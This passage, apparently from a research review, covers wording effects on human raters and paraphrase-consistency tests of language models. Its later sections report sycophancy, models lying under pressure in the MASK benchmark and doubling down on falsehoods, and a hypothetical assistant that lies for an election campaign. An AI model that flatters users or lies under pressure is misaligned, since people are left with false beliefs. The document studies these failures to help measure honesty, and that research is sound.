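A weak contrast between the wordings is unlikely to be the reason. On a scale from 1 (most concrete) to 4 (most abstract), trained coders gave the concrete English versions an average of 1.67 and the abstract ones 3.27. Even if the effect is real, concreteness may not explain it, because some pairs also differed in other ways. For example, the concrete statement about Dickens starts with the poet, whereas the abstract one starts with the play. The evidence that emphasis affects which errors people notice is therefore a better reason to take construal seriously than the evidence on concrete wording.

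### Telling the explanations apart

All three explanations could be partly right about the same pair of sentences. "Less harmful" may take longer to read, suggest that pipes are fairly safe and draw attention to pipes. A researcher can separate these effects by changing the study in ways that should affect only one of them.

The table shows what each account predicts for the 8-point gap in favour of "more harmful". The predictions follow from the accounts and are not results.

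| Change to the study | Fluency | Implied information | Construal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell raters that a computer picked the wording at random | Gap stays | Gap shrinks | Gap stays |
| Print the "more harmful" version in pale type | Gap shrinks or reverses | Gap stays | Gap stays |
| Add "Both are very harmful" to each version | Gap stays | Gap shrinks | Gap mostly stays |
| Show both wordings together and ask for a rating of each | Gap stays or grows | Gap shrinks | Gap shrinks |

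Researchers can tell raters that a computer chose randomly between the two sentences, so the choice carries no information about pipes. If the gap in ratings then shrinks, implied information was probably responsible. If it stays, any of the three explanations could still be right, because people may draw inferences from wording without noticing, as Sher and McKenzie's participants seemed to do, and so may be unable to stop when told. Skylark warned his participants but didn't tell them he had assigned the wordings at random, so his warnings don't settle this.

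Printing only the "more harmful" version in pale type, which is harder to read, should reduce its advantage in the ratings if that advantage comes from ease of reading. Printing both versions in pale type would be a weaker test, since it could lower both ratings equally and leave the gap unchanged. The text must stay legible, or raters will have to guess the words.

**The stated magnitude.** This test adds a sentence saying that both products are very harmful, so that "less harmful" can no longer suggest otherwise. It is probably the most useful of the four tests for an AI answer, because adding the sentence also repairs the answer. Raters should score only the comparison, since the added sentence makes a separate claim.

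When people see **both wordings together**, neither is the speaker's sole choice, and each supplies the emphasis that the other lacks. One wording is still easier to read, and the difference may be more noticeable. According to the discrepancy-attribution hypothesis, which *Revisiting the Effect of Discrepant Perceptual Fluency on Truth Judgments* set out to test in two online studies, a statement seems truer when it is unexpectedly easy to read after several harder ones. A ratings gap that remains when the wordings appear together therefore supports fluency as the explanation. We learn little if the gap disappears, because raters who see that the sentences mean the same may give them equal scores, whatever caused the original gap.

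Comparing ratings of true and false claims can also help explain why ratings moved. Easier text should raise ratings of both, while emphasising a mistake should mainly lower ratings of false claims. The effect of a suggestion should depend on what the rater believes. For example, "less harmful" should bother someone who thinks both products are dangerous more than someone who thinks both are mild.

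### Whether a shift is an error

In *The Psychology of Framing*, Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) review research on how wording affects people in politics, health, law and other areas. They conclude that framing effects "reflect a sensible response to messages that communicate different information". This supports the view that a shift in ratings needn't be a mistake.

However, the review also covers wordings that aren't equivalent, such as calling the events of January 6, 2021 in Washington a violent insurrection or legitimate political discourse. Responding differently to those descriptions is easier to defend than giving different accuracy scores to "A won more votes than B" and "B won fewer votes than A".

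Researchers also can't safely assume a typical effect size. Flusberg and colleagues ask why some messages are powerful and others ineffective, and stress that the effects are not inevitable. In this section alone, effects range from about 0.1 for colour contrast and the repeated studies of concrete wording to 0.81 for the basketball player, and they don't all involve the same kind of judgement.

Whether a rater has made an error depends on what "accuracy" means. On a strict view, an answer is accurate if what it states is true. Equivalent sentences then deserve equal scores, and any difference caused by wording is an error. On a broader view, an accurate answer must also avoid misleading readers, so a rater may be right to give a lower score to wording that suggests something false.

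In an invented case, a patient asks an AI assistant about having a knee replaced at Northfield Hospital, and the assistant answers, "At Northfield, 97 percent of knee-replacement patients survive the first 90 days." The figure matches the hospital's records. But the national survival rate is 99.7 percent, so the death rate at Northfield is ten times the national rate.

The answer is true, but McKenzie and Nelson's experiments suggest that people will take "97 percent survive" as a sign of better survival than usual. The rewrite "At Northfield, 3 percent of knee-replacement patients die within the first 90 days" correctly suggests that deaths are unusually common there.

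Now suppose that raters can see both the hospital's records and the national rate. Here are two possible results:

| Result | "97 percent survive" | "3 percent die" | Strict view | Broader view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 95 | Error | Reasonable |
| 2 | 95 | 70 | Error | Error |

The wording effect is 25 points in both cases, but in the second, raters scored the misleading version higher. So some shifts are errors even on the broader view. Identifying them requires checking whether the suggestion is false and whether raters gave the version that makes it a lower score.

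Supporters of the strict view can argue that omitting the national rate makes the answer incomplete and unhelpful, and that raters can score those faults separately. An answer's literal claims are also easier to check than its suggestions, which depend on the reader. For example, a surgeon who knows the national rate won't be reassured by 97 percent. If accuracy covers whatever a reader might infer, two careful raters may disagree about an answer even when they agree on all the facts.

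Supporters of the broader view can reply that the patient will choose a hospital based on what the answer leads them to believe. On the strict view, a model could get full marks for accuracy while regularly leaving people with false beliefs.

An evaluator can take account of both views by asking raters two questions: "Is the statement true?" and "Would it leave a typical reader believing something false?" The Northfield answer should get a yes to both. The two wordings should get the same score on the first question but may get different scores on the second. A single accuracy score would mix the two judgements, so nobody could tell whether a rater who gave 70 doubted the hospital's figure or objected to the impression it gave.

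Even on the strict view, wording may help raters who can't look anything up and have to estimate how likely a claim is to be true. If an assistant's mistakes tend to come in awkward sentences, raters who doubt awkward sentences will be right more often. This is Sher and McKenzie's argument applied to truth. It doesn't justify relying on wording once raters have the official record in front of them.

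The argument also assumes that the writer's choice of words depends on the facts, and it isn't obvious that an AI model's does. Suppose a model writes "survive" for 80 percent of hospitals with above-average survival and 40 percent of the others. If the two kinds of hospital are equally common, a reader who sees "survive" can be 67 percent confident that survival is above average (0.8 ÷ 1.2). If the model writes "survive" 80 percent of the time for both kinds, the word gives the reader no information, and their confidence should stay at 50 percent. Training on human ratings could move a model towards using "survive" equally often for both kinds, if raters prefer the word and the model learns to use it everywhere.

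When an experiment assigns wordings at random, an answer's wording carries no information about its accuracy, but raters usually don't know that. Judging accuracy partly by wording may be reasonable given what they know and still lead them to a false conclusion. This is a good reason to report the resulting shift in ratings as an effect of the wording, without calling the raters irrational.

### A procedure for evaluators

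An evaluator who finds a difference between two wordings can work through it in this order, though the first step has to come before anyone rates anything:

1. Decide whether accuracy means truth alone or also covers misleading suggestions, and tell the raters. If both matter, ask about them separately.
2. If noise could explain the difference, collect more ratings before looking for a cause.
3. Repeat the entailment check on the pairs with the largest differences, and remove any pair that fails.
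4. Ask some of the raters who gave low scores what was wrong. Their answers may show that they misread the sentence, doubted the claim or objected to a suggestion, though people don't always know why they gave a score.
5. Compare the results for true and false claims.
6. If the cause is still unclear, test new raters with the implied magnitude stated in both versions, and then with the favoured version in pale type.
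7. If a suggestion seems responsible, check it against the facts.

The verdict then depends on the cause and on the meaning of accuracy chosen in the first step:

| Why raters gave one wording a lower score | Truth alone | Truth and misleading suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| It was harder to read | Error | Error |
| They misread who did what | Error | Error |
| It suggested something false | Error | Correct |
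| It suggested something true that they disliked | Error | Error |
| They couldn't check the claim and took the wording as a clue to its truth | Reasonable if the clue is reliable | Reasonable if the clue is reliable |

When ratings shift because raters erred, the evaluator can collect ratings of both wordings of each claim and average them, so that no model gains from its phrasing. When raters were right to object to a misleading wording, averaging would hide a real fault, so the evaluator should keep the scores for the wording the model used.

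## Running a paraphrase test on a model

In a paraphrase test, a researcher rewords the question instead of the answer and checks whether a model still gives the same reply. The test has four steps:

1. Write several wordings of each question and check that they ask the same thing.
2. Collect the model's answers, either one fixed answer to each wording or many sampled ones.
3. Decide which answers match in meaning.
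4. Calculate how consistent the answers are.

The check in step 1 works much like the entailment check for rewritten answers, but when a question has fixed answer options, whoever paraphrases it should see the options and leave them unchanged. In an example from *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, had to reword a survey question that was an incomplete sentence. Without the answer options, it misread the question and wrote five versions that nobody could answer using those options. When it was also given the options, all five versions kept the intended question.

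In step 2, the researcher chooses a temperature, the setting that controls how much chance affects a model's choice of words. At zero, the model always picks the most likely word, so in principle a changed answer must come from the changed wording. But a single answer, like a rater's true-or-false verdict, doesn't show how large the change was. It stays the same if a rewording lowers the probability of "yes" from 95 to 55 percent, but switches if the probability drops from 51 to 49 percent. Sampling many answers at a higher temperature shows the size of the change. The researcher then also needs repeated answers to identical wording, to measure how much answers vary by chance, just as a rating study needs a control group.

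Step 3 is harder than it sounds. "Alvarez won" and "Brandt lost" match in meaning only if there were two candidates. A model that names Sydney as Australia's capital under one wording and Melbourne under another is wrong both times but inconsistent, and a researcher who records only "right" or "wrong" will miss the change.

### Three measures on one data set

Suppose a researcher asks a model about four runoff elections, using "Did Alvarez win more votes than Brandt?" and "Did Brandt win fewer votes than Alvarez?" with the names changed each time. The model answers each wording ten times. These are the numbers of correct answers:

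| Election | "More" | "Fewer" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 6 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 22 of 40 | 22 of 40 |

Accuracy is 55 percent under both wordings, so comparing the totals would suggest that wording made no difference.

The simplest measure of consistency is the share of pairs that agree. Pairing every "more" answer with every "fewer" answer gives 100 pairs per election. All 100 agree for elections 1 and 4, and 60 agree for election 2. For election 3, both answers are right in 12 pairs (2 × 6) and both are wrong in 32 (8 × 4), so 44 agree. Overall, 304 of the 400 pairs agree, or 76 percent.

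Even when the wording is the same, pairs of answers agree only 82 percent of the time on average, so rewording accounts for about 6 points of that figure's 24-point shortfall from perfect agreement.

Choi (2025), in *RoParQ*, introduced a measure called XParaCon, short for cross-paraphrase consistency. It starts with the model's accuracy on each wording of a question and takes the standard deviation of those accuracies. It then averages the standard deviations over all the questions and converts the result to a logarithm:

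XParaCon = −log₂(average standard deviation)

With two wordings, the standard deviation is half the gap between the accuracies. The gaps in the example are 0, 0.4, 0.4 and 0, so the standard deviations are 0, 0.2, 0.2 and 0, with an average of 0.1. XParaCon is −log₂(0.1), or about 3.3. The score rises by one point each time the average standard deviation halves. If accuracy never changed, the average would be zero and the score infinite.

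A third approach splits the variation in the answers into parts due to topic, wording and sampling. Huang and colleagues used it for their political statements, comparing each rewrite with its original. With a right answer counted as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the formulas and results for the election data are:

| Source of variation | How to calculate it | Variance | Typical difference |
|---|---|---|---|
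| Topic | Average each question's two accuracies, then take the variance of those averages | 0.197 | 0.63 |
| Wording | Square the gap between the two accuracies, halve it, then average over questions | 0.040 | 0.28 |
| Sampling | Take the variance of repeated answers to one wording, then average | 0.080 | 0.40 |

The last column is the square root of twice the variance, expressed in the original units. For wording, it is the typical size of the difference between the two versions of a question.

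The wording figure still includes some sampling noise, because ten answers give only a rough estimate of the accuracy for each wording. The expected noise is the sampling variance divided by the number of answers, here 0.080 ÷ 10 = 0.008, or a fifth of the wording figure. With only one answer per wording, the figure would include all of the sampling noise, and nobody could separate it from the effect of wording. Huang and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each statement, which makes this problem negligible.

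### Consistent models can be wrong

XParaCon measures how consistent a model's accuracy is across wordings, so a less accurate model can score higher. On Choi's mathematics questions, Mistral 7B got 34 percent right and scored 2.73. Llama 3.1 8B got 74 percent right but scored 1.92, because its accuracy varied more between wordings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on both measures, with 96 percent right and a score of 5.16, which corresponds to an average standard deviation of about 3 percentage points.

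Choi tested three wordings of each question, with the answer options in eight different orders. He counted Llama 3.1 8B as reliable on a wording if it chose the right option in all eight orders, and kept only the questions where it was reliable on one or two of the three wordings. About a third of the questions qualified. The scores therefore describe unusually troublesome questions, and they are particularly unfavourable to Llama 3.1 8B, the model Choi used to select the questions.

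This also complicates his attempt to train models to be more consistent. Llama's score on general knowledge rose from 2.19 to 2.63 after training. But the questions were chosen because the untrained Llama had answered them inconsistently, so almost any change to the model could have looked like an improvement. Two other small models, which weren't used to choose the questions, improved by only 0.19 and 0.07. Llama also became more consistent at mathematics, but its accuracy fell from 74 to 69 percent.

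### Political statements in different forms

Huang and colleagues asked four models to act as voters and rate each policy statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). They used two sizes each of Gemma 3 and Qwen3, whose weights are public. The sizes ranged from 4 to 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, which is small by current standards. These are the typical changes in rating that follow from their published variances:

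| Rewrite | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active or passive | 1.11 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| "It is X that" | 1.23 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| "What X does is" | 1.20 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| Verb to noun | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.28 |

Rewording changed the ratings from three of the models by between half a point and just over one point, and usually changed Qwen3 14B's ratings by less. The policy mattered more than the wording, since Gemma 3 4B's ratings of two different policies typically differed by more than two points.

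These figures show the size of each change but not its direction, so increases and decreases don't cancel out as they do in a wording effect. They can't be compared directly with people's half-point preference for "more" over "less" in Skylark's experiments.

The "It is X that" and "What X does is" versions changed ratings more than the passive did, but they also add presuppositions, so people may have been responding partly to a slightly different claim. Passives and verb-to-noun changes better isolate the effect of grammar.

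In both families, the larger model's ratings changed less under every rewrite, partly because they were more moderate overall. With "It is X that", for example, Gemma 3 12B's ratings changed less than the 4B model's, but they also varied less between policies, so the wording variance was 33 percent of the topic variance in both models. The improvement was clearer with passives, where this ratio fell from 28 percent in the 4B model to 14 percent in the 12B model.

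Huang and colleagues also counted how often a model took the wrong side after a rewrite. They included only pairs in which the model clearly agreed or disagreed with both versions. Depending on the rewrite, the error rate ranged from 3.5 to 27 percent for Gemma 3 4B and from 0 to 14.3 percent for Qwen3 14B. The rates were highest for rewrites that reversed the meaning, for instance by adding "not", which should have made the model change sides. Qwen3 14B took a clear side on only about half of the statements, so its lower error rates are based on fewer statements.

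To find where in a model the rating shifts, the researchers copied internal values from its processing of the original statement into its processing of the rewrite. Copying the output of a middle or late layer, just before the model gave its rating, often restored the original rating. This shows where a researcher can reverse the shift, though the shift may begin earlier.

### Questions with correct answers

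*Same Question, Different Answers* tested 13 models at temperature zero on factual and mathematical questions. The researchers labelled each answer to a factual question as correct, incorrect or not attempted. They then calculated two rates. One is how often the label for the original question differed from the most common label across all its wordings. The other is how often the wordings of one question produced at least two different labels. The highest rates were 23 and 47 percent, both from small Qwen3 models. Here are the figures for a small model and for GPT-4.1, one of the strongest in the study:

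| Questions | GPT-4.1: original differs | GPT-4.1: any conflict | Qwen3 1.7B: original differs | Qwen3 1.7B: any conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 13.9% | 29.7% | 21.8% | 47.2% |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 9.1% | 21.0% | 23.1% | 39.2% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 3.1% | 15.1% | 11.4% | 31.7% |
| Harder mathematics (MATH-500) | 4.9% | 7.7% | 11.9% | 21.5% |

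Qwen3 1.7B's accuracy on TruthfulQA was 16.9 percent both with the original questions and when the researchers took the most common label across wordings. Although 23 percent of its labels changed, accuracy stayed the same because gains on some questions cancelled out losses on others, as in the election example.

A conflict can mean that the model guessed under one wording and declined to answer under another. On SimpleQA, Qwen3 1.7B got only about 1 percent of the questions right, so most of its conflicts must have been between a wrong answer and no answer. This is inconsistent, but it is a different fault from asserting two incompatible facts.

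The conflict rate also rises with the number of wordings. If each paraphrase has an independent 5 percent chance of changing the label, one paraphrase will change it for 5 percent of questions, and eight will produce at least one change for 34 percent (1 − 0.95⁸). Studies that use different numbers of wordings should therefore compare pairs of answers.

Faulty paraphrases matter more for good models, because when a model rarely changes its answer, a few bad paraphrases can account for much of the inconsistency that a test finds. When the researchers added GPT-5 as an extra checker of the school mathematics paraphrases, the share of original answers that differed from the majority fell from 3.1 to 2.0 percent for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7 to 1.4 percent for GPT-4.1 mini. For the smallest Qwen3 model, it rose from 17.7 to 18.8 percent.

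### Changing words and changing grammar

*Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) compared the effects of two kinds of rewording on 23 models. One replaced words with synonyms, and the other changed the sentence structure, for example from active to passive. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, synonyms lowered accuracy by an average of 7.7 percentage points, and structural changes lowered it by 1.6. The gap between the two was smaller on the other two benchmarks, which tested reading comprehension and clinical advice.

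The synonyms sometimes changed the meaning as well as the style. In one of the paper's examples, the correct answer to a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow is "Hierarchy of needs", the established name of his theory. The reworded version offers "Ladder of necessities". A student who knew the theory might hesitate too, so the 7.7-point drop probably overstates how much models are affected by rewording that keeps the meaning. Giving the reworded questions to people who know each subject would show how much of the drop comes from changes in meaning.

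Kostić and colleagues also found that larger models lost more accuracy on MMLU, which seems to contradict the results on political statements. But a model scoring near chance has little accuracy to lose. Llama 3.2 1B got 25.7 percent right, about what guessing among four options would give, and lost 0.9 points. GPT-OSS-120b got 86.1 percent right and lost 9.7 points. Replacing technical terms would also lower accuracy most where a model had learned the right term. On the other two benchmarks, larger models tended to lose less accuracy.

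In several studies, models had trouble with opposites and negations. In *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency* (2026), Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues reworded yes-or-no questions with synonyms, antonyms and two strengths of agreement-seeking phrase. Many models said "yes" more often when the question sought agreement, and they were especially vulnerable to antonyms. The researchers found signs that some of these tendencies were present before the later stages of training, which didn't fully remove them. In *Prompting from the bench* (2025), which asked models to interpret the ordinary meaning of words, adding a negation to a question about agreement changed the rate of one judgement by 44 to 46 percentage points in two versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

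A model's consistency score depends on how agreement is measured. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) asked models to judge people's behaviour and opinions using five similar instructions. In most cases, four of the five produced the same judgement, which the researchers call relatively stable. That is 80 percent agreement, but if only two judgements are possible, at least three of the five must always agree, so the score can't fall below 60 percent. Comparing the judgements in pairs gives a lower score for the same four-to-one split, because only 6 of the 10 possible pairs agree, or 60 percent.

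### How much of the inconsistency comes from scoring

A test can also make a model look inconsistent by marking correct answers wrong. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that this explains much of the sensitivity reported in earlier studies. They tested seven models on questions from six benchmarks, using 12 templates that varied the instructions and the answer format.

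One common way to score a model on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, is to compare the probabilities it assigns to the options, without reading a written reply. With this method, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy ranged from 25 to 90 percent depending on the prompt template, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. The standard deviation fell to half a point when a second language model read the replies and judged whether they matched the correct answer. On one set of mathematics problems, a rule-based program that recognised equivalent expressions gave results about as stable as the language model judge's.

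The objection also applies to part of Kostić and colleagues' results. On their reading comprehension questions, synonyms lowered GPT-4.1 mini's score by 4.5 points when its answer had to match the expected text exactly, but by 1.9 points on a measure of similarity in meaning. Some of that difference may be because the similarity measure gives partial credit for wrong answers, so the score falls less.

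This objection applies much less to Huang and colleagues, whose models replied with a single digit, so there was no phrasing to misread. *Same Question, Different Answers* already used language models as judges for its factual questions. It accepted a label only if at least three of the four judges agreed, including both stronger ones.

Hua and colleagues' own check by human annotators also limits the objection. The annotators marked answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. Correctness was the same under every template for 73 percent of the questions, but for only 52 percent on a set of very difficult science questions. Even on ARC-Challenge, where Gemma 2's average accuracy hardly moved, 14 percent of questions switched between right and wrong. The researchers see the high agreement as support for their view, but here too a steady average hides changes in individual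 answers. Because the templates left the questions unchanged, the study can't show how models respond to reworded questions.

A language model judge can add variation. For Gemini 2.0 Flash on ARC-Challenge, the standard deviation across templates was 0.5 points when a GPT model judged the answers and 2.0 points when Gemini 2.0 Flash judged them. Researchers can measure this variation by having the judge score some answers twice and having people check a sample of the answers whose labels changed.

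### Frontier models in 2026

The tests of factual questions above cover models such as GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini, which OpenAI released in 2025. A more recent study, *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026), asked 106 models about 20 personal decisions, including what to name a cat and whether to rent or buy a home. It tested both options for each decision, so a model's preference for one of them would cancel out.

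Each question came in a neutral form, with "right?" at the end or with "maybe?" at the end. These are the average percentages of "yes" answers:

| Wording of the neutral question | Neutral | "Right?" | "Maybe?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is Luna the better choice?" | 48 | 41 | 68 |
| The same, after naming both options | 31 | 29 | 59 |
| "Should I go with Luna?" | 71 | 54 | 75 |

With the first wording, adding "right?" made some older models slightly more likely to say yes, by 4 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 7 for Claude 3 Haiku. It made many newer models much less likely to say yes, by 28 points for GPT-6.1 Sol, 32 for Claude Fable 5 and 39 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. But some signs of what the user wants still seem to sway these newer models. When the user said "I've settled on Luna" before asking the neutral question, 105 of the 106 models said yes more often, by 24 points on average.

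"Right?" and "maybe?" suggest different things about the user, so swapping them is not a strict paraphrase. Replacing "right?" with "correct?" is much closer to one. Models that responded strongly to one of these generally responded strongly to the other (r = 0.89), but Claude Fable 5's drop was 32 points with "right?" and 42 with "correct?". Each figure is based on about 160 replies per wording, so some of that difference may be due to chance.

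In Parikh's results, the measured effect of "right?" also depends on the wording chosen as neutral. Averaged over all the models, "right?" lowered agreement by 7 points compared with the first neutral question, by 1 point compared with the one that named both options, and by 17 points compared with "Should I go with Luna?" A researcher who tested only one neutral wording could therefore report a strong effect or almost none. Parikh recommends comparing "right?" and "maybe?" directly, because the gap between them was 21 to 30 points under all three wordings and appeared in nearly every model, old or new.

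## What paraphrase consistency says about honesty

The argument for treating paraphrase consistency as a sign of honesty is that an honest model should report the same belief however a question is worded. If an honest model believes Alvarez beat Brandt in a runoff, it should say yes whether someone asks if Alvarez won more votes than Brandt or if Brandt won fewer votes than Alvarez. If it says yes to one question and no to the other, at least one answer doesn't express a settled belief.

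A model will answer consistently if it has a settled belief, understands both questions and reports what it believes. If its answers are inconsistent, at least one of these conditions has not been met. Consistency doesn't prove that all three have been met, because a model can also repeat a lie or a mistake under every wording.

Part of the argument is true by definition. Researchers disagree about whether language models have beliefs, so Ren and colleagues define a model's belief as the answer it gives when it isn't under pressure to lie, provided that answer is consistent with its answers to related questions. For example, a model that believes Paris is the capital of France should also give directions to Paris when asked the way to the capital. On this definition, contradictory answers can't express a belief.

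### Two benchmarks that use consistency differently

*A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (2024) notes that some researchers define an honest model as one that expresses its knowledge without deception or inconsistency. The survey's own definition requires a model to know what it knows and to express that knowledge faithfully, but doesn't mention consistency.

Chern, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *BeHonest*, use the wider definition. Their benchmark scores models on knowing their own limits, avoiding deceit and being consistent. It has four tests of consistency, and these are the results for three of the nine models:

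| Test | Measure | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the prompt's capitals, spacing or separators | Gap between best and worst accuracy | 2.1 points | 5.3 points | 3.3 points |
| Show examples in which the right answer is always A | Share of accuracy lost | 7.7% | 31.0% | 82.1% |
| Ask if the model's own answer is reasonable | Says yes | 87.0% | 94.4% | 47.6% |
| Ask "Are you sure?" and suggest a wrong answer | Keeps its answer | 94.2% | 33.6% | 73.8% |

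Llama 3 70B endorsed its own answers more often than any other model, but it was the quickest to abandon them when a user objected. A model can evidently be consistent in one way and inconsistent in another, so a single consistency score may hide such differences. None of the four tests rewords questions as a paraphrase test does. The closest changes only the layout and compares total accuracy instead of individual answers.

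Chern and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark doesn't separate dishonesty from inability. A model might change its answer to please the user, or because it predicts text from probabilities, and small changes can alter the result. Some models also corrected a wrong first answer when the user expressed doubt, which the "Are you sure?" test counts as inconsistency.

In the MASK benchmark, Ren and colleagues use consistency to find out what a model believes before they pressure it to lie. They ask about each factual claim three times, with two additional indirect questions for yes-or-no claims. If the answers agree, they count it as a lie when the model contradicts those answers under pressure. They record conflicting answers as a lack of belief, so nothing the model says about that claim can count as a lie.

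Like a paraphrase test, MASK therefore measures consistency, but it varies the pressure to lie rather than the wording. GPT-4o had the best overall consistency score in BeHonest, but it lied in 44.5 percent of the MASK examples. When Ren and colleagues later asked it about its replies in a way designed to remove the pressure, its admissions and denials matched MASK's scoring in 83.6 percent of cases, so most of the lies don't seem to be scoring errors.

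The ten models in the main MASK results lied in 26.6 percent (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) to 63 percent (Grok 2) of examples. They date from 2024 and early 2025, so the figures don't describe today's models. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). The larger models also passed the belief consistency checks more often, so in this group consistency tended to rise as honesty scores fell.

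Some of that may come from the scoring. Suppose two models each contradict 40 percent of their consistent beliefs, which the benchmark counts as lying. The benchmark will record lies in 20 percent of examples for a model with consistent beliefs about half the claims, and in 36 percent for a model with consistent beliefs about 90 percent of them. The second model looks less honest only because it has more beliefs to contradict.

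### Which models a paraphrase test can tell apart

Imagine four models working as assistants for Brandt's campaign, which wants people to think that Brandt won. In fact, Alvarez did. Here is what each model says:

| Model | "Did Alvarez win more votes than Brandt?" | "Did Brandt win fewer votes than Alvarez?" | What it says without the campaign's instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Yes | Yes | Alvarez won |
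| Lying | No | No | Alvarez won |
| Mistaken | No | No | Brandt won |
| Uncertain | Yes | No | Sometimes Alvarez, sometimes Brandt |

A paraphrase test identifies only the uncertain model. Checking answers against the official count separates the honest model from the lying and mistaken ones, but those two give the same wrong answers. A researcher can tell them apart only by seeing how each answers when it has no reason to lie.

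A correct answer can still be a lie. If a model wrongly believes that Brandt won, but tells Alvarez's supporters that Alvarez did because they want to hear it, the model is consistent and accurate but dishonest.

A paraphrase test can also reward a model for repeating a lie. According to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, one of the six kinds of pressure in MASK tests whether a model "doubles down" on a falsehood it has already told. If a researcher asks both Alvarez questions in one conversation, a model that repeats its lie will pass as consistent, while one that admits the truth the second time will fail. Asking each question in a new conversation avoids penalising the admission, but a model that lies every time will still pass.

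The uncertain model's fault was stating a guess as fact. It could have been both honest and consistent by saying "I don't know" both times. Whether stating the guess as fact counts as dishonest depends on the definition. Chern and colleagues would mark the model down, while Ren and colleagues would record that it had no belief.

A model can answer inconsistently even when it has the information. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-R1*, trained a model to write paraphrases that keep a question's meaning but cause other models to answer it wrongly. They tested each of those models only on questions it had first answered correctly. With the larger version of their paraphraser, GPT-5 got 9.9 percent of these SimpleQuestions items wrong after one paraphrase, and 26 percent wrong after at least one of five. For Qwen2.5 3B, a much smaller model, the figures were 40 and 87 percent.

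Yu and colleagues think such failures show that a model can have learned a fact and still not state it reliably. Their method probably overstates how often this happens. A language model judged whether each paraphrase kept the meaning, and the paraphraser had learned to satisfy that same judge, so it may also have learned to change the meaning in ways the judge misses. Some of the original correct answers must also have been lucky guesses, especially for Qwen2.5 3B, which got only 21 percent of the questions right. Still, given the GPT-5 results, it is hard to attribute every contradiction to ignorance, and even harder to attribute it to deceit.

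### Consistent answers and correct answers

If consistent answers were usually correct, a paraphrase test would at least help rule out the lying and mistaken models. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, tested this with 34 models and about 53,000 multiple-choice questions, each asked in its original form and in five paraphrases. On average, models gave the same answer to all six versions of 70 to 85 percent of the questions, depending on the benchmark.

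More consistent models were also more accurate among those with more than 15 billion parameters (ρ = 0.79), but less accurate among smaller ones (ρ = −0.51). Lunardi and colleagues suggest that weak models may repeat an answer because they process the question too poorly for a change of wording to affect them, but add that this doesn't explain why the most consistent of these models are wrong most often.

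In the published scores, four of the smaller models, from three different families, have identical accuracy on all six benchmarks, to two decimal places, and two others differ from them by 0.01 on a single benchmark. All six models average 24 percent, about chance level. They probably chose the same option number every time, whatever the question, which would make them perfectly consistent but usually wrong. They make up about a quarter of the smaller models, so without them the negative correlation might be much weaker or even positive.

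Consistency is therefore evidence about accuracy only when a model's answers depend on the question. Researchers can check this by including questions with different right answers and seeing whether the model's answers differ too. They could extend the Alvarez questions with elections that the other candidate won.

### Adding a sentence instead of rewording the question

A correlation across models doesn't show whether a particular answer is right. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, compared four ways of judging that. One is their own method, cross-contextual consistency (C3), which leaves the question unchanged but puts a sentence before it that is on the same topic and doesn't help answer it. For example, before asking which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019, they add that an artist might release an EP in any year of their career.

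The researchers collect 30 answers to the original question and 30 with added sentences, then measure how far the two sets differ:

C3 = 1 − (distance between the two sets of answers, from 0 to 1)

In a simplified example, a model names one EP in 90 percent of its original answers and another in 10 percent. With the added sentences, the shares are 60 and 40 percent. Thirty percent of the answers have moved from one EP to the other, so the distance is 0.3 and C3 is 0.7. Wu and colleagues use a more complicated distance that also works for long answers, but they got largely the same results with a simpler one.

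They compared C3 with agreement among repeated answers to the same wording, agreement among answers to paraphrases, and the model's stated confidence. The table gives each method's AUROC, averaged over 16 models. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so random scores would give 0.5.

| Benchmark | C3 | Repeated answers | Paraphrases | Stated confidence |
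|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday knowledge (CommonsenseQA) | 0.722 | 0.643 | 0.634 | 0.542 |
| Arithmetic (SVAMP) | 0.917 | 0.861 | 0.841 | 0.532 |
| School statistics (MMLU) | 0.597 | 0.577 | 0.547 | 0.496 |
| Long factual answers (FActScore) | 0.873 | 0.858 | 0.828 | 0.496 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 0.847 | 0.812 | 0.778 | 0.528 |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 0.823 | 0.792 | 0.773 | 0.490 |

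On all six benchmarks, paraphrasing the question did slightly worse than repeating it, by at most 0.034. Wu and colleagues think this is because the language model that writes the paraphrases sometimes changes the question's meaning. If so, checking the paraphrases more strictly might close the gap. The models' stated confidence was almost useless, since they often reported nearly 100 percent confidence in wrong answers.

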